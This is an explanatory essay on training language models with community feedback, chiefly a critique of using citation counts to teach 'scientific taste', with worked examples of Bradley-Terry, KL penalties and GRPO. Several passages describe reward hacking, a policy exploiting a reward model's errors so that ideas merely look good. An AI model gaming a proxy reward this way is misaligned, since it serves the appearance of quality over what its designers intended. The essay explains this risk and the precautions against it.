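# Learning scientific taste by reinforcement learning from community feedback

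## How models learn from preferences

Reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) trains language models on records of how a community received earlier work. One model learns to predict which of two items the community received better. Its predictions then serve as the reward for training a second model, which produces new items of the same kind. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to research. The items are papers and research ideas, and the record of reception is the citation count. The aim is to teach a model scientific taste, roughly the ability to judge and propose research worth doing. RLCF is a variation on the method used to train most chatbots.

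A supervisor has to decide which of two proposed research projects a doctoral student should spend a year on. One abstract proposes a more stable way to train a model, and the other a cheaper way to produce training data. If she is experienced, her judgment may well be good, but nobody can give her the correct answer to check it against.

For some tasks, a program can check whether a model's answer is correct. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives two examples. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, a program can compare the answer with the correct sum, 77. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, a unit test (a few lines of code that run the function on known cases) can check that it returns 55 for the tenth. A program can run either kind of check on a million answers without having to interpret them.

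No such program exists for the abstracts. The student will carry out one project, so nobody sees how the other would have gone. If the project fails, the idea may have been poor or the student unlucky. Two competent supervisors with all the facts could still disagree, because one cares about applications and the other about theory. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out that the same difficulty arises with humour, since a user may want funny replies but it is very hard to write down criteria for funniness that a computer could optimise.

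Preference learning builds on people's ability to compare. Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and Tong and colleagues add that comparing two research ideas is easier than scoring a single idea.

### Policy, reward and reward model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, guided by a score. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that keeps a room at 70°F. At each step it reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and gets one point if the room is within two degrees of the target and none otherwise. The rule that picks the action is the policy, and the points are the reward. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random, but over many attempts, training shifts the policy towards actions that earned points.

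When the learner is a language model, the policy is the model itself. The prompt takes the place of the room temperature, and the whole reply counts as one action. The thermostat's designer could write the reward in a line, but nobody can do that for a helpful reply or a promising research idea. So the designers train another model, called the reward model, to calculate the reward.

### Human feedback in three steps

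Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to build and use a reward model. Lambert traces its modern form to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of gameplay. Researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous. RLHF starts with a model that can already follow instructions.

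The first step is to collect comparisons, in which raters pick the better of the replies to a prompt. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became the template for later models, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage, and raters ranked four to nine replies to each. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. Lambert estimates that good preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. Each comparison records only which reply the rater judged better, and both may be wrong.

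The second step turns choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength, a score s, and that the scores fix the chance of one item beating another:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

If A has a score of 1 and B has a score of 0, then exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, so the probability that A is preferred is 2.72 / 3.72, or about 0.73. Scores of 11 and 10 also give 0.73, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5.

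Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number. For each recorded pair, the training procedure uses the formula to compute the probability of the rater's choice from the model's scores. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the model scored A at 1 and B at 0. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31, and a small adjustment widens the gap between the scores. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and an adjustment nearly three times as strong pushes the scores the other way. After training on many thousands of pairs, the model can score replies that no rater has seen.

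The formula makes a strong assumption about people by placing all their preferences on a single scale. If A beats B with probability 0.73, and B beats C with the same probability, then A has to beat C with probability 0.88. Real preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Raters also disagree because they want different things, and the reward model has to combine their preferences into one number. Chaudhari and colleagues point to a more basic assumption, that something like a reward function governs people's choices and that a neural network can approximate it. The formula also doesn't fix a zero point, so a reward model could put the supervisor's two abstracts in the right order even when neither deserves a year of work.

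In the third step, the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts for this step. The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one somebody wants. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) prefers the name "reward model" because it describes a target for optimisation without implying an accurate picture of human values. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without achieving what its designers meant it to measure. Any proxy leaves some room for this, and longer or harder optimisation makes it more likely.

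The usual precaution is a penalty for drift. The designers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, and training maximises

reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. For each reply the policy writes, the natural logarithm is taken of the ratio between the reply's probability under the policy and its probability under the frozen copy, and the results are averaged. If the policy's replies are ten times as probable as they were under the frozen copy, the divergence is about 2.3. The constant β multiplies the divergence to give the amount subtracted from the reward, which in this example is about 0.07 at β = 0.03 and about 0.002 at β = 0.001.

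Chaudhari and colleagues explain that reward models can give badly wrong values to inputs unlike those in their training data, and that a policy that moves far from its starting point produces such inputs. Training therefore penalizes the policy for moving away from that point. The penalty limits the damage a bad reward can do, but it does not improve the reward model. It also limits how much the policy can learn from a good reward.

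### Scoring against the group

A raw reward is hard to use by itself. A score of 0.6 might be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one, so the algorithm needs some idea of what to expect. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm of the early RLHF work, trains an additional large model to estimate it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without that extra model. The policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and each reply's advantage is its standing within the group:

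advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Replies with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less.

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem eight times, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Many developers therefore filter their problems before training and, according to Lambert, keep those that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

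Critics object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the answers agree, and one variant of GRPO omits this step. Without it, a single right answer among eight gets +0.875 instead of +2.65, which may be a disadvantage if the model has most to learn from hard problems.

GRPO also uses PPO's cap on each round of updates. With a typical setting, once a good reply is 20 percent more probable than when the policy generated it, the algorithm stops raising its probability. The cap restrains how much the policy changes from one batch to the next, while the drift penalty discourages it from moving away from its starting point over the whole run.

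GRPO judges each research idea relative to the others in its group. If all eight ideas in a group are feeble, GRPO will still make the best one more probable, provided the reward model scores it highest. Like Bradley-Terry scores, this comparison doesn't measure whether any of the ideas was worth having.

### Verifiable rewards and preference rewards

The same algorithm can use rewards from very different sources. When a program can check the answer, as with the sum of primes or the Fibonacci function, researchers call the training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR produced the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. It usually needs no reward model, and it gives the policy much less to exploit, because the surest way to earn the reward for a sum of primes is to add them correctly. Developers can therefore optimize the policy much harder. Lambert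 describes runs that repeat the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, and many teams have dropped the drift penalty altogether.

Preference rewards can train models on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, which include most of what people ask of each other. However, the policy can learn to exploit any error in the reward model. A research idea that merely looks good to the reward model gets as much reward as one that is good, whereas a wrong answer to the primes question gets none, however well it is phrased. RLHF practitioners therefore keep the penalty and watch for the point at which more training starts to make the replies worse.

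### The community in place of the raters

RLCF keeps the three steps of RLHF but replaces hired raters with feedback a community has already given, in this case citations. First, Tong and colleagues pair papers from the same field and period and treat the one with clearly more citations as preferred. Second, they train a preference model, Scientific Judge, to predict the preferred paper in each pair. Third, they use Scientific Judge as the reward model for Scientific Thinker, a policy that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. Both training stages use GRPO with a drift penalty. One advantage of this approach is scale, since the citation record supplied 720,341 pairs without paid raters. Tong and colleagues also argue that individual raters' choices cannot by themselves reflect what a whole community prefers.

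In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues) proposed "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback" (RLCF) for models that write Community Notes, the short corrections that users of the social network X attach to posts and rate for helpfulness. Tong and colleagues used the same name for their work on scientific taste in March 2026. The initials also refer to an unrelated technique in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which grades replies against a list of requirements.

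The scientific version mixes the two kinds of reward. Scientific Judge writes out some reasoning and then answers A or B, instead of producing a Bradley-Terry score. Because the citation counts are on record, a program can mark that answer right or wrong, so Tong and colleagues correctly call this a verifiable reward. However, the program checks only which paper gathered more citations, and the supervisor wanted to know which project deserved the year.

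Scientific Thinker has no answer key, because the ideas it generates are too new to have citations. Its reward is based on Scientific Judge's preferences. Tong and colleagues set β, which controls how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model, at 0.03 for the judge and 0.001 for the idea generator. The penalty is thirty times weaker for the generator, even though its less reliable reward would seem to call for a stronger one. The low setting may have done little harm, because they trained the generator on only 4,000 seed papers and a short run limits drift by itself. In a longer run, it would leave the generator much freer to exploit the judge's mistakes.

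## What "scientific taste" means when it is defined by impact

Many scientists who write about taste treat it as personal. In *A question of taste* (2013), the cell biologist Timothy Mitchison lists his tastes as microscopes, chemistry and the spatial organization of cytoplasm, and hopes that young scientists will find and celebrate theirs. The microbiologist Roberto Kolter, in *Asking a question* (2024), calls the choice of research questions "deeply personal and subjective". In *Conversation with Chen-Ning Yang*, the physicist traces taste to talent, family, early teachers, temperament and luck, and says taste matters "not only for issues with large impact".

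Others describe a skill that some people have more of than others. In a passage that The Marginalian (2012) reprints, W. I. B. Beveridge describes a flair for choosing profitable lines of investigation. He says people with this flair may be unable to explain their choices, and only the results can show how reliable their feelings are. On the podcast Night Science, the biologist Robert Weinberg talks about distinguishing important research from research that produces a lot of data on trivial questions, which concern very few people.

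Tong and colleagues are interested in the skill, although they cite Mitchison's essay when they introduce the term. If results are the only test of taste, a program needs a measure of results to learn it, and they choose citations.

### The definitions

Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as skill at both judging and proposing ideas that have "the potential for long-term scientific impact". They added "long-term" in the revision, having required only "high potential impact" in the first version.

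The formal version starts from a published paper p. Let c_t(p) be the number of new citations it receives in year t after publication. This number is random, since the same paper could have had better or worse luck, and E[c_t(p)] is its expected value. The paper's impact is the sum of these expected values over all future years:

I(p) = lim (N → ∞) of E[c_1(p)] + E[c_2(p)] + … + E[c_N(p)]

If a paper can expect 10 citations in its first year and half as many in each year after that, its impact is 20.

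Judgement is accuracy on pairs of papers from the same field and period. The correct label for a pair is

y(a, b) = 1 if I(a) > I(b), and 0 otherwise

and a model's judgement capability, JudgeCap, is the probability that its answer matches the label on a randomly drawn pair. Ideation capability, ThinkerCap, is the average impact of the ideas a model proposes, taken over the seed papers s that it reads:

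ThinkerCap = E_s[ I(idea proposed from s) ]

A model has strong scientific taste if it scores high on both.

Nobody can observe I(p) directly. We can only observe a count up to some date, which depends partly on chance and covers a short part of the paper's life. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they use a finite number of years, which can be small. For their test on papers from 2025, they took the counts on July 22, 2026, when the papers were about seven to eighteen months old.

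### Infinite sums

The sum in the definition can be infinite. A paper with one expected citation every year forever has infinite impact, and so does a paper with fifty. Neither impact is greater than the other, so the label is 0 whichever paper comes first, and the winner depends on the order in which the two are presented.

Tong and colleagues fix this in an appendix by comparing the papers before taking the limit. They add up each paper's expected citations over N years and subtract the other paper's total from paper a's. If the difference converges to a positive number or grows without bound as N increases, a has the higher impact. Suppose two papers can each expect five citations a year forever, except that a expects eight in its first year. Both totals are infinite, but the difference is 3 for every N, so a has the higher impact.

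The repair works whenever the difference has a limit, and it need not have one. Imagine two papers whose readers meet at conferences held every other year, in alternate years:

| Year | Expected citations of a | Expected citations of b | Lead of a in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | +1 |

If the pattern continues, the lead changes every year, so neither paper has the higher impact. The appendix states that the limit must exist and notes that it always does when, from some year on, one paper's expected citations never fall below the other's. Tong and colleagues call this a mild assumption, and for most real pairs it probably is. But the main text leaves out the condition and presents the label as well defined even when both sums diverge. This omission doesn't affect the experiments, which use finite counts.

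An infinite horizon is a problem even when the limit exists. Suppose paper b gets 1,000 more citations than paper a in its first decade, and after that a gets one more than b every century. Paper a catches up after about 100,000 years and its lead then grows forever, so it has the higher impact. That isn't what people mean when they ask which of two papers matters more. A fixed horizon of, say, twenty years would remove both problems, but someone would have to justify that number.

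The repair also fails to carry over to ideation. The appendix ends by asserting that JudgeCap and ThinkerCap both depend only on which paper of a pair has the higher impact. That is true of JudgeCap. ThinkerCap is an average, and an average depends on the sizes of the numbers. Take two models that each propose one idea from each of three seed papers, with these impacts:

- Model A: 100, 1 and 1, an average of 34
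- Model B: 2, 2 and 2, an average of 2

Model A has the higher ThinkerCap. If the 100 were 3 instead, model A would still win on the first seed paper and lose on the other two, so the ordering of every pair would stay the same, but its average would drop to about 1.7 and model B would be ahead. The ordering of pairs therefore doesn't determine which model has the higher ThinkerCap. If even one of the three ideas had infinite impact, the average would also be infinite. One could extend the repair by averaging over the seed papers at N years, subtracting, and then taking the limit, but Tong and colleagues don't do this.

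This matters outside the appendix because the experiments measure the idea generator by its win rate, the share of seed papers on which its idea beats a rival's. In the original example, model B wins two times out of three, but its average impact is one-seventeenth of model A's. A few papers collect a large share of all citations, so win rate and average impact could easily disagree. Win rate favours a researcher who is reliably a little better than others, while ThinkerCap favours one with a rare enormous success, and plenty of scientists would see taste in the rare success.

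### An idea is not yet a paper

I(p) measures the impact of published papers, but ThinkerCap applies it to ideas. Scientific Thinker writes a title and an abstract for a study that nobody has carried out. The number of citations the study would get depends on who does it, whether it works, how well they write it up and whether another group publishes first. One could average over these possibilities, but the average would differ between a doctoral student with one graphics card and a company with thousands.

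Tong and colleagues get around this in the instructions to the judge. When Scientific Judge compares two generated ideas, the prompt describes them as papers, tells the model to suppose that they came out at the same time, and asks which has the higher citation count. The prompt therefore assumes that both projects succeeded at least well enough to publish. A supervisor choosing a project for her student can't assume this, and much of her skill lies in guessing which project will fail partway through. Tong and colleagues list assessing feasibility among the things that a broader notion of taste might include.

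### Hume, Kant and the citation count

Why should citations measure taste at all? Tong and colleagues give a short philosophical argument, which comes to this:

1. Scientific taste is more than private preference, so it has a standard.
2. The standard is the joint verdict of qualified judges, as Hume held, or a sense that people share, as Kant held.
3. In science, citations record that verdict.
4. So a model that learns to predict citations learns scientific taste.

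Most scientists would agree that taste has some standard, since they trust some colleagues' judgement more than others'. Using citations in place of qualified judges is harder to justify.

In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume says a true judge needs five things: good sense, delicacy, practice, comparison and freedom from prejudice. He thinks people who have all five are rare even in the most cultured ages, and that their joint verdict sets the standard of taste. He rejects the idea that all tastes are equal. To him, ranking the minor poet Ogilby as Milton's equal is like claiming that a molehill is as high as a mountain.

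Authors who cite papers usually have the practice Hume requires of a critic, since they have spent years in the field, and most have the good sense to follow an argument. It is less clear that they make the comparisons he requires. Hume's critic has weighed many works against each other, whereas an author who cites paper a may never have seen paper b. The label on a matched pair comes from comparing two citation totals, and perhaps no one has ever compared the papers themselves. Hume's critic must also be free of prejudice and forget whether the author is a friend or a rival, but researchers can cite their friends, their own earlier work, or the person they expect to referee the manuscript.

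Delicacy is the ability to notice small things, and Hume explains it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The bystanders laugh at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. A citation count does not measure delicacy, because a reference adds one to the total whether the citing author checked every step of a proof or skimmed the abstract. The count also gives every publishing author a vote, and prolific authors many, so a majority can outvote the few who notice more, as the bystanders would have outvoted the kinsmen.

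The story also bears on whether the judges' verdict makes a work good or only reveals that it is. Hume's own view isn't obvious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* warns that his archaic terms invite conflicting readings. In the story, at least, the key was in the cask before anybody found it, and Hume adds that the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had looked. Scientific results resemble the key in this respect, since a theorem is true or false whatever the experts think of it. If so, the experts' verdict is evidence of merit, and a record of that verdict is indirect evidence. Tong and colleagues' definition treats the record as merit itself.

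Hume does have one test that suits citations, the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, while authority or prejudice can make a bad poet popular only for a while. A sum of citations over all future years is in the spirit of this test, but eighteen months is too short to apply it. Hume also expected learned opinion to last less well than poetry. He thought nothing was "more liable to the revolutions of chance and fashion" than the supposed decisions of science, by which he meant mainly systems of philosophy and theology.

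Kant is an odder source of support for this definition. In *The Critique of Judgement*, he describes taste as a shared sense, in which people free their judgement from personal quirks by weighing it against the possible judgements of others, rather than their actual ones. He denies that the validity of taste could rest on "a collection of votes". For him, letting other people's judgements settle one's own is heteronomy, the opposite of the independence that taste requires, and a hundred voices praising a poem don't prove that it is beautiful. He allows that agreement can count as proof in theoretical matters, where the fact that many people have seen something the same way may be good grounds for believing it. Tong and colleagues could therefore appeal to Kant on the evidential value of agreement if scientific merit is a theoretical matter, but then his account of taste no longer applies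 to it.

Citations have a better defence than either philosopher gives. Citing carries risks, since a researcher who builds on a bad method may lose months of work, and referees can object to the references in a manuscript. The people who cite are also specialists. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) explains how specialists can reach a common verdict when each understands only a tiny part of science. A scientist can judge her own work and some neighbouring work, and her neighbours can judge work a little further away. These overlapping areas form chains that link the whole of science, so scientific opinion is divided into thousands of fragments held by different people.

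Polanyi gives an example of such opinion at work. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments which seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire could give it up to a hundred electron volts of energy. If true, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi thought they missed nothing by ignoring it. In this case, a low citation count would have been an accurate measure of the paper's worth.

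The defence is strongest where the citing author has used the work and would have suffered if it were wrong, and weakest for a reference in an introductory list, which takes a few seconds to add and counts just as much. Adding up many citations cancels out individual mistakes, but not mistakes that a whole field shares. Polanyi accepts that scientific opinion sometimes errs and suppresses original work for a time. He reckons that quantum theory, which Planck discovered in 1900, took eleven years to gain final acceptance. He thinks the risk is worth taking because, without a strong common opinion, cranks would overrun the journals.

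### Predicting, judging and choosing

Even if citations did record the verdict of qualified judges, predicting that verdict would not be the same as judging well. A court reporter may be able to predict a judge's rulings without knowing much law. If a field began citing only papers with short titles, the model that preferred short titles would have the highest JudgeCap and therefore, by the definition, excellent judgement.

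Polanyi judges the merit of scientific work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. He divides scientific value into accuracy, importance for the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of the subject. These criteria don't reduce neatly to a single scale. He thinks the discovery of Neptune, for example, was very daring but had little importance for the wider system. The criteria can also conflict, because plausibility and scientific value favour work that conforms to current beliefs, while originality favours work that breaks with them. A referee can apply all of these criteria, conclude that a paper is poor, and still correctly expect it to receive a thousand citations.

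The right choice of problem depends on who will do the work, which neither JudgeCap nor ThinkerCap takes into account. Polanyi says that a scientist should pick a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy *for him*, because either mistake wastes his abilities. The supervisor may think the project on a more stable training method is better and still give her student the one on cheaper data, because he is good at data and three large laboratories are already working on stability. Choosing well can even mean passing over the work likely to be best received. According to *Deep Reads*, the biologist Max Delbrück always told his students not to do fashionable science.

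The three abilities surely overlap. In one example from Tong and colleagues, Scientific Judge compares an optimisation algorithm with a method for producing training data. It picks the algorithm, partly on the grounds that algorithms last while data pipelines change often. A supervisor might value the algorithm more for the same reason. But the model's reasoning also includes "citation momentum", which is useful to her only if she wants to know what will be popular.

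There is also a practical case for learning taste from the publication record. *My Research Process*, a guide to developing research taste, points out that it can take months to learn whether a research idea was good, so beginners should draw on a mentor's judgement and on what has worked in published papers. Citation counts are a crude summary of what worked, but they exist for millions of papers, and there is no comparable archive of mentors' judgements.

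### Three awkward papers

The definition is easiest to defend for a much-cited software library such as Open3D, which processes three-dimensional data and appears in Tong and colleagues' reference list. Researchers who use such a tool often cite it, so its citation count follows its usefulness fairly well, and building a tool that thousands of people need is worthwhile. But the citations came largely from years of programming and maintenance, and from the luck of being the library that everybody adopted. The idea of writing a library for three-dimensional data had little to do with it, so a generator that proposed another one would deserve no credit for Open3D's citations.

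Suppose a correct result gets one citation a year for forty years, until somebody finds a use for it, and then fifty a year for the next twenty. A rival paper gets twenty a year for five years and is then forgotten. After sixty years the totals are 1,040 and 100, and I(p), which weights early and late citations equally, ranks the neglected paper well ahead. After five years, however, the totals are 5 and 100. Tong and colleagues keep a training pair if the counts differ by at least 8 and by at least 30 percent of the higher count, so if they took their counts at five years, they would keep this pair with the wrong label. They acknowledge that some papers with high potential have few citations at first, and suggest modelling how citations develop over time. That would help with results that are recognized late, but not with those the field never notices. Because I(p) is an expected value,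 it can allow for a paper that was merely unlucky, but a result that the field was always going to overlook has low impact by definition, even if it is correct.

The definition works worst for findings that are famous and wrong. Suppose that a striking psychological effect collects 300 citations before a larger study fails to reproduce it. Papers that report or debate the failure have to cite the original, which raises its impact further. A careful study from the same year with a dull but correct result has 20 citations. The original had more impact, but few people would call it better science. Someone could fairly argue that the question was worth asking even though the answer was wrong, and that a supervisor who backed the study showed good taste. But that defends only the choice of question. Scientific Judge reads the abstract, which contains both the question and the false answer, and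 in training it would be rewarded for preferring that abstract to the dull one.

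## Citations, votes and reviews as evidence of quality

A hired rater compares two replies directly, whereas Tong and colleagues infer each preference from two separate citation counts. To see what this step assumes, it helps to split a citation count into three factors:

citations = N × e × q

N is the number of researchers who write about the subject, e is the share of them who come across the paper, and q is the share of those who cite it. Only q has much to do with quality. Suppose 1,000 researchers write about paper A's subject, half of them see the paper, and 4 percent of those cite it, so it gets 20 citations. Suppose also that 200 researchers write about paper B's subject, half of them see the paper, and 10 percent of those cite it, so it gets 10. The label then marks A as the paper the community preferred, although a researcher who saw B was two and a half times as likely to cite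 it.

Matching makes the audiences more alike. Tong and colleagues pair papers from the same subcategory of arXiv, an online archive, and from a similar date. But the subcategories are broad, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge. Matching within the machine learning subcategory could pair a paper on chatbots with one on forecasting electricity demand, and far more people write about chatbots. Matching also does little to equalise e, since a laboratory with a publicity team can reach many more readers than a doctoral student.

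Even the publication dates within a pair can differ enough to matter. Tong and colleagues describe the two papers in each training pair as coming from the same year, and their collection runs to December 2025. By then a paper from January 2024 had been out for almost two years, and one from December 2024 for only one. A few months hardly matter for a pair from 2010.

Even with equal audiences and exposure, q would measure approval only if researchers cited work because they thought well of it. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that researchers choose references mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work, and that they cite only a small fraction of the relevant sources. Even Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, noted that citations reflect a source's utility rather than its elegance or quality. A supervisor might accept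 utility as the measure, but the count also includes references that dispute the paper.

### The pairing rule

Three examples show how the two conditions for a training pair, a gap of at least 8 citations and of at least 30 percent of the higher count, work together:

| Citations | Gap | Gap as a share of the higher count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 2 | 8 | 80% | Kept |
| 12 and 5 | 7 | 58% | Dropped |
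| 40 and 30 | 10 | 25% | Dropped |

When the higher count is 26 or less, the minimum gap of 8 is the stricter condition. Above 26, the 30 percent condition is stricter, so if the more cited paper has 100 citations, the other must have 70 or fewer.

Under this rule, a paper with fewer than eight citations can lose a comparison but never win one, and two such papers are never compared. Such papers may make up a large part of the literature. According to *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, nearly 40 percent of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations within three years. If other fields are at all similar, many recent papers can enter the training data only on the losing side of a comparison. The judge is then not trained to tell sound obscure papers from poor ones, which is a large part of what a supervisor or referee does.

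Of the 720,341 training pairs, 598,426 (83 percent) come from physics, 75,530 from computer science and 32,182 from mathematics. The remaining 14,203 come from economics, electrical engineering, quantitative biology, quantitative finance and statistics. Every pair counts equally in training, so physicists' citing habits carry about eight times the weight of computer scientists'. A paper can also appear in several pairs, so any chance effect on its citation count affects all of them.

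### An early lead

Researchers find many of the papers they cite in other papers' reference lists, so each citation makes the next one a little more likely. Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and every later author cites one or the other with a probability proportional to its current count. By the time they have 100 citations between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. Of those 99 splits, 82 are wide enough to pass the pairing rule, so one paper would count as better 83 percent of the time, although the two are equally good. If the later authors ignored the counts and tossed a coin, this would happen only about 9 percent of the time.

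Real authors presumably fall somewhere in between. Matching papers by field and date doesn't help here, because the two in the example could have come out on the same day in the same subcategory.

But luck does less harm to training than this suggests, because Scientific Judge is given only titles, abstracts and dates, which don't reveal which paper happened to get an early mention. If luck reverses 20 percent of the labels at random, a judge that always picks the better paper will match the other 80 percent. No other strategy will do better, so training would still push the judge towards the better paper. The larger Scientific Judge matches about 83 percent of the labels on its main test, where the citation gaps are wider than in training, so luck can have reversed at most about 17 percent of those labels.

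Distortions tied to something visible in the abstract are more dangerous. If papers on a fashionable topic attract citations regardless of merit, a judge that scores the topic higher will match more labels, and more data will strengthen this bias. An author's fame is an intermediate case, because the judge doesn't see names but an abstract can reveal which laboratory wrote it.

### Other records of reception

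Citations are one of several records that could serve as community feedback. Each has its own weaknesses:

| Record | Who provides it | How soon | Cost to the developer | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Authors of later papers | Years | Low | Size of the audience, exposure, early leads, references of convenience |
| Conference review scores | A few assigned reviewers | Months | Low if the scores are public, but reviewing takes experts a lot of time | Individual opinion, small numbers |
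| Altmetric attention score | Journalists, bloggers, social media users, authors of patents and policy documents | From days | Low | Newsworthiness, publicity |
| Forum votes | Users who read the discussion | From minutes | Low | Length and style, early posting, visible scores |

Reviewers come closest to answering the supervisor's question, because their job is to read the paper and judge it. They also score it before its reception can influence them. Altmetric tracks online mentions of research and combines them into a weighted score. Tong and colleagues note that this score measures attention rather than scientific quality.

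They test whether a judge trained on citations can also predict peer-review scores and Altmetric scores, which measure online attention. It does well on both, but the tests pair papers whose scores differ greatly. For the review test, they took submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2026. Within each year, they removed the half with the least confident reviewers and the half on which reviewers disagreed most, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the rest by average score. The median gap in the resulting 611 pairs is 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, roughly an 8 against a 2. For the Altmetric test, they required a gap of at least 96 points and at least half of the higher score. Agreement on such pairs suggests that citations, reviews and online attention can all separate a celebrated paper from a very weak or unnoticed one, but a supervisor choosing between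 two decent proposals needs a finer distinction.

### Preference models trained on votes

Developers were training preference models on community feedback well before Tong and colleagues used citations. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the number of paid comparisons they needed. They first trained a preference model on pairs of texts from sources such as StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on a small set of comparisons for the task at hand. With a 52-billion-parameter model, the first stage improved accuracy on most of their tests, especially when there were fewer than about 10,000 pairs for the task.

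Askell and colleagues also found that models that had learned only to tell good text from bad transferred better to new tasks than models that had learned to rank one text above another. The first group was about 5 percent more accurate on average after 500 pairs of task-specific training, and about 2 percent more accurate after 5,000. They suggest that ranking teaches a rigid order, which the model has to undo when a new task orders things differently. An experiment with synthetic data supported this explanation. Scientific Judge learns from ranked pairs, so it may face the same difficulty wherever ranking papers by quality gives a different order from ranking them by citations.

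In another experiment, they replaced the worse text in each Reddit pair with a model-written one. The new pairs worked better on two tests that also contain model-written text. This matters for RLCF because Scientific Judge trains on published papers but, when used as a reward model, compares only model-written ideas.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used far more votes in *WorldPM*. They tried StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, and chose StackExchange because it gave the best results. From it they took about 15 million pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the person who asked the question accepted it, and the answer with the higher score is the preferred one.

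These pairs are closer to a rater's comparison than citations are, since both answers appear on the same page and a voter may well have read both. There is also no minimum gap in votes. When Wang, Lin and colleagues sorted the pairs by gap, models trained on pairs that differed by one or two votes did about as well as models trained on pairs that differed by eleven or more. The main exception was one benchmark, where the narrow pairs gave 80 percent accuracy and the wide ones 85. If citations worked the same way, Tong and colleagues could drop their minimum gap of 8 and keep many more pairs. But a gap of two citations between papers with different readers is probably weaker evidence of quality than a gap of two votes on a shared page.

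Training on more votes improved some kinds of judgement but not others. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and tracked their progress on tests from outside the forum. Models of every size became steadily better at spotting flawed answers, such as a well-written reply that misses the question. On tests with a right answer, such as mathematics and programming, the largest model improved on all of them, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none. On tests of subjective preference, such as which of two chatbot replies users liked better, more votes didn't help models of any size and sometimes made them worse.

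Choosing between two promising projects looks more like those subjective tests than like checking a program. Meanwhile, the models kept getting better at predicting StackExchange votes outside their training data. Scientific Judge likewise gets better at predicting citations as its training data grows, but the forum results are a reason not to assume that its agreement with a good supervisor also grows.

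Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute part of the problem to answer length. Longer answers tend to win votes, and the models learned this first. Early in training, they picked the preferred answer 82 percent of the time when it was the longer one and 57 percent when it was the shorter. With more training, the second figure rose slowly and the first stayed about the same. Throughout, the models' choices followed length more closely than the voters' choices did. Larger models and more data weakened this bias, so the models' choices conflicted with those of test raters who liked long replies. When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on most of the subjective tests, but extra training data still brought no improvement. They suspect there are other conflicts of taste that they couldn't measure.

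Wang, Lin and colleagues also asked whether votes that look wrong are noise. They scored the pairs with an existing reward model and removed those where it disagreed with the voters. This helped a great deal with Quora, raising accuracy on one benchmark from 69 to 85 percent, but made little difference with StackExchange. A model trained only on the removed pairs learned nearly the opposite of the usual preferences. They conclude that the removed pairs reflect genuine human preferences and that developers should keep them.

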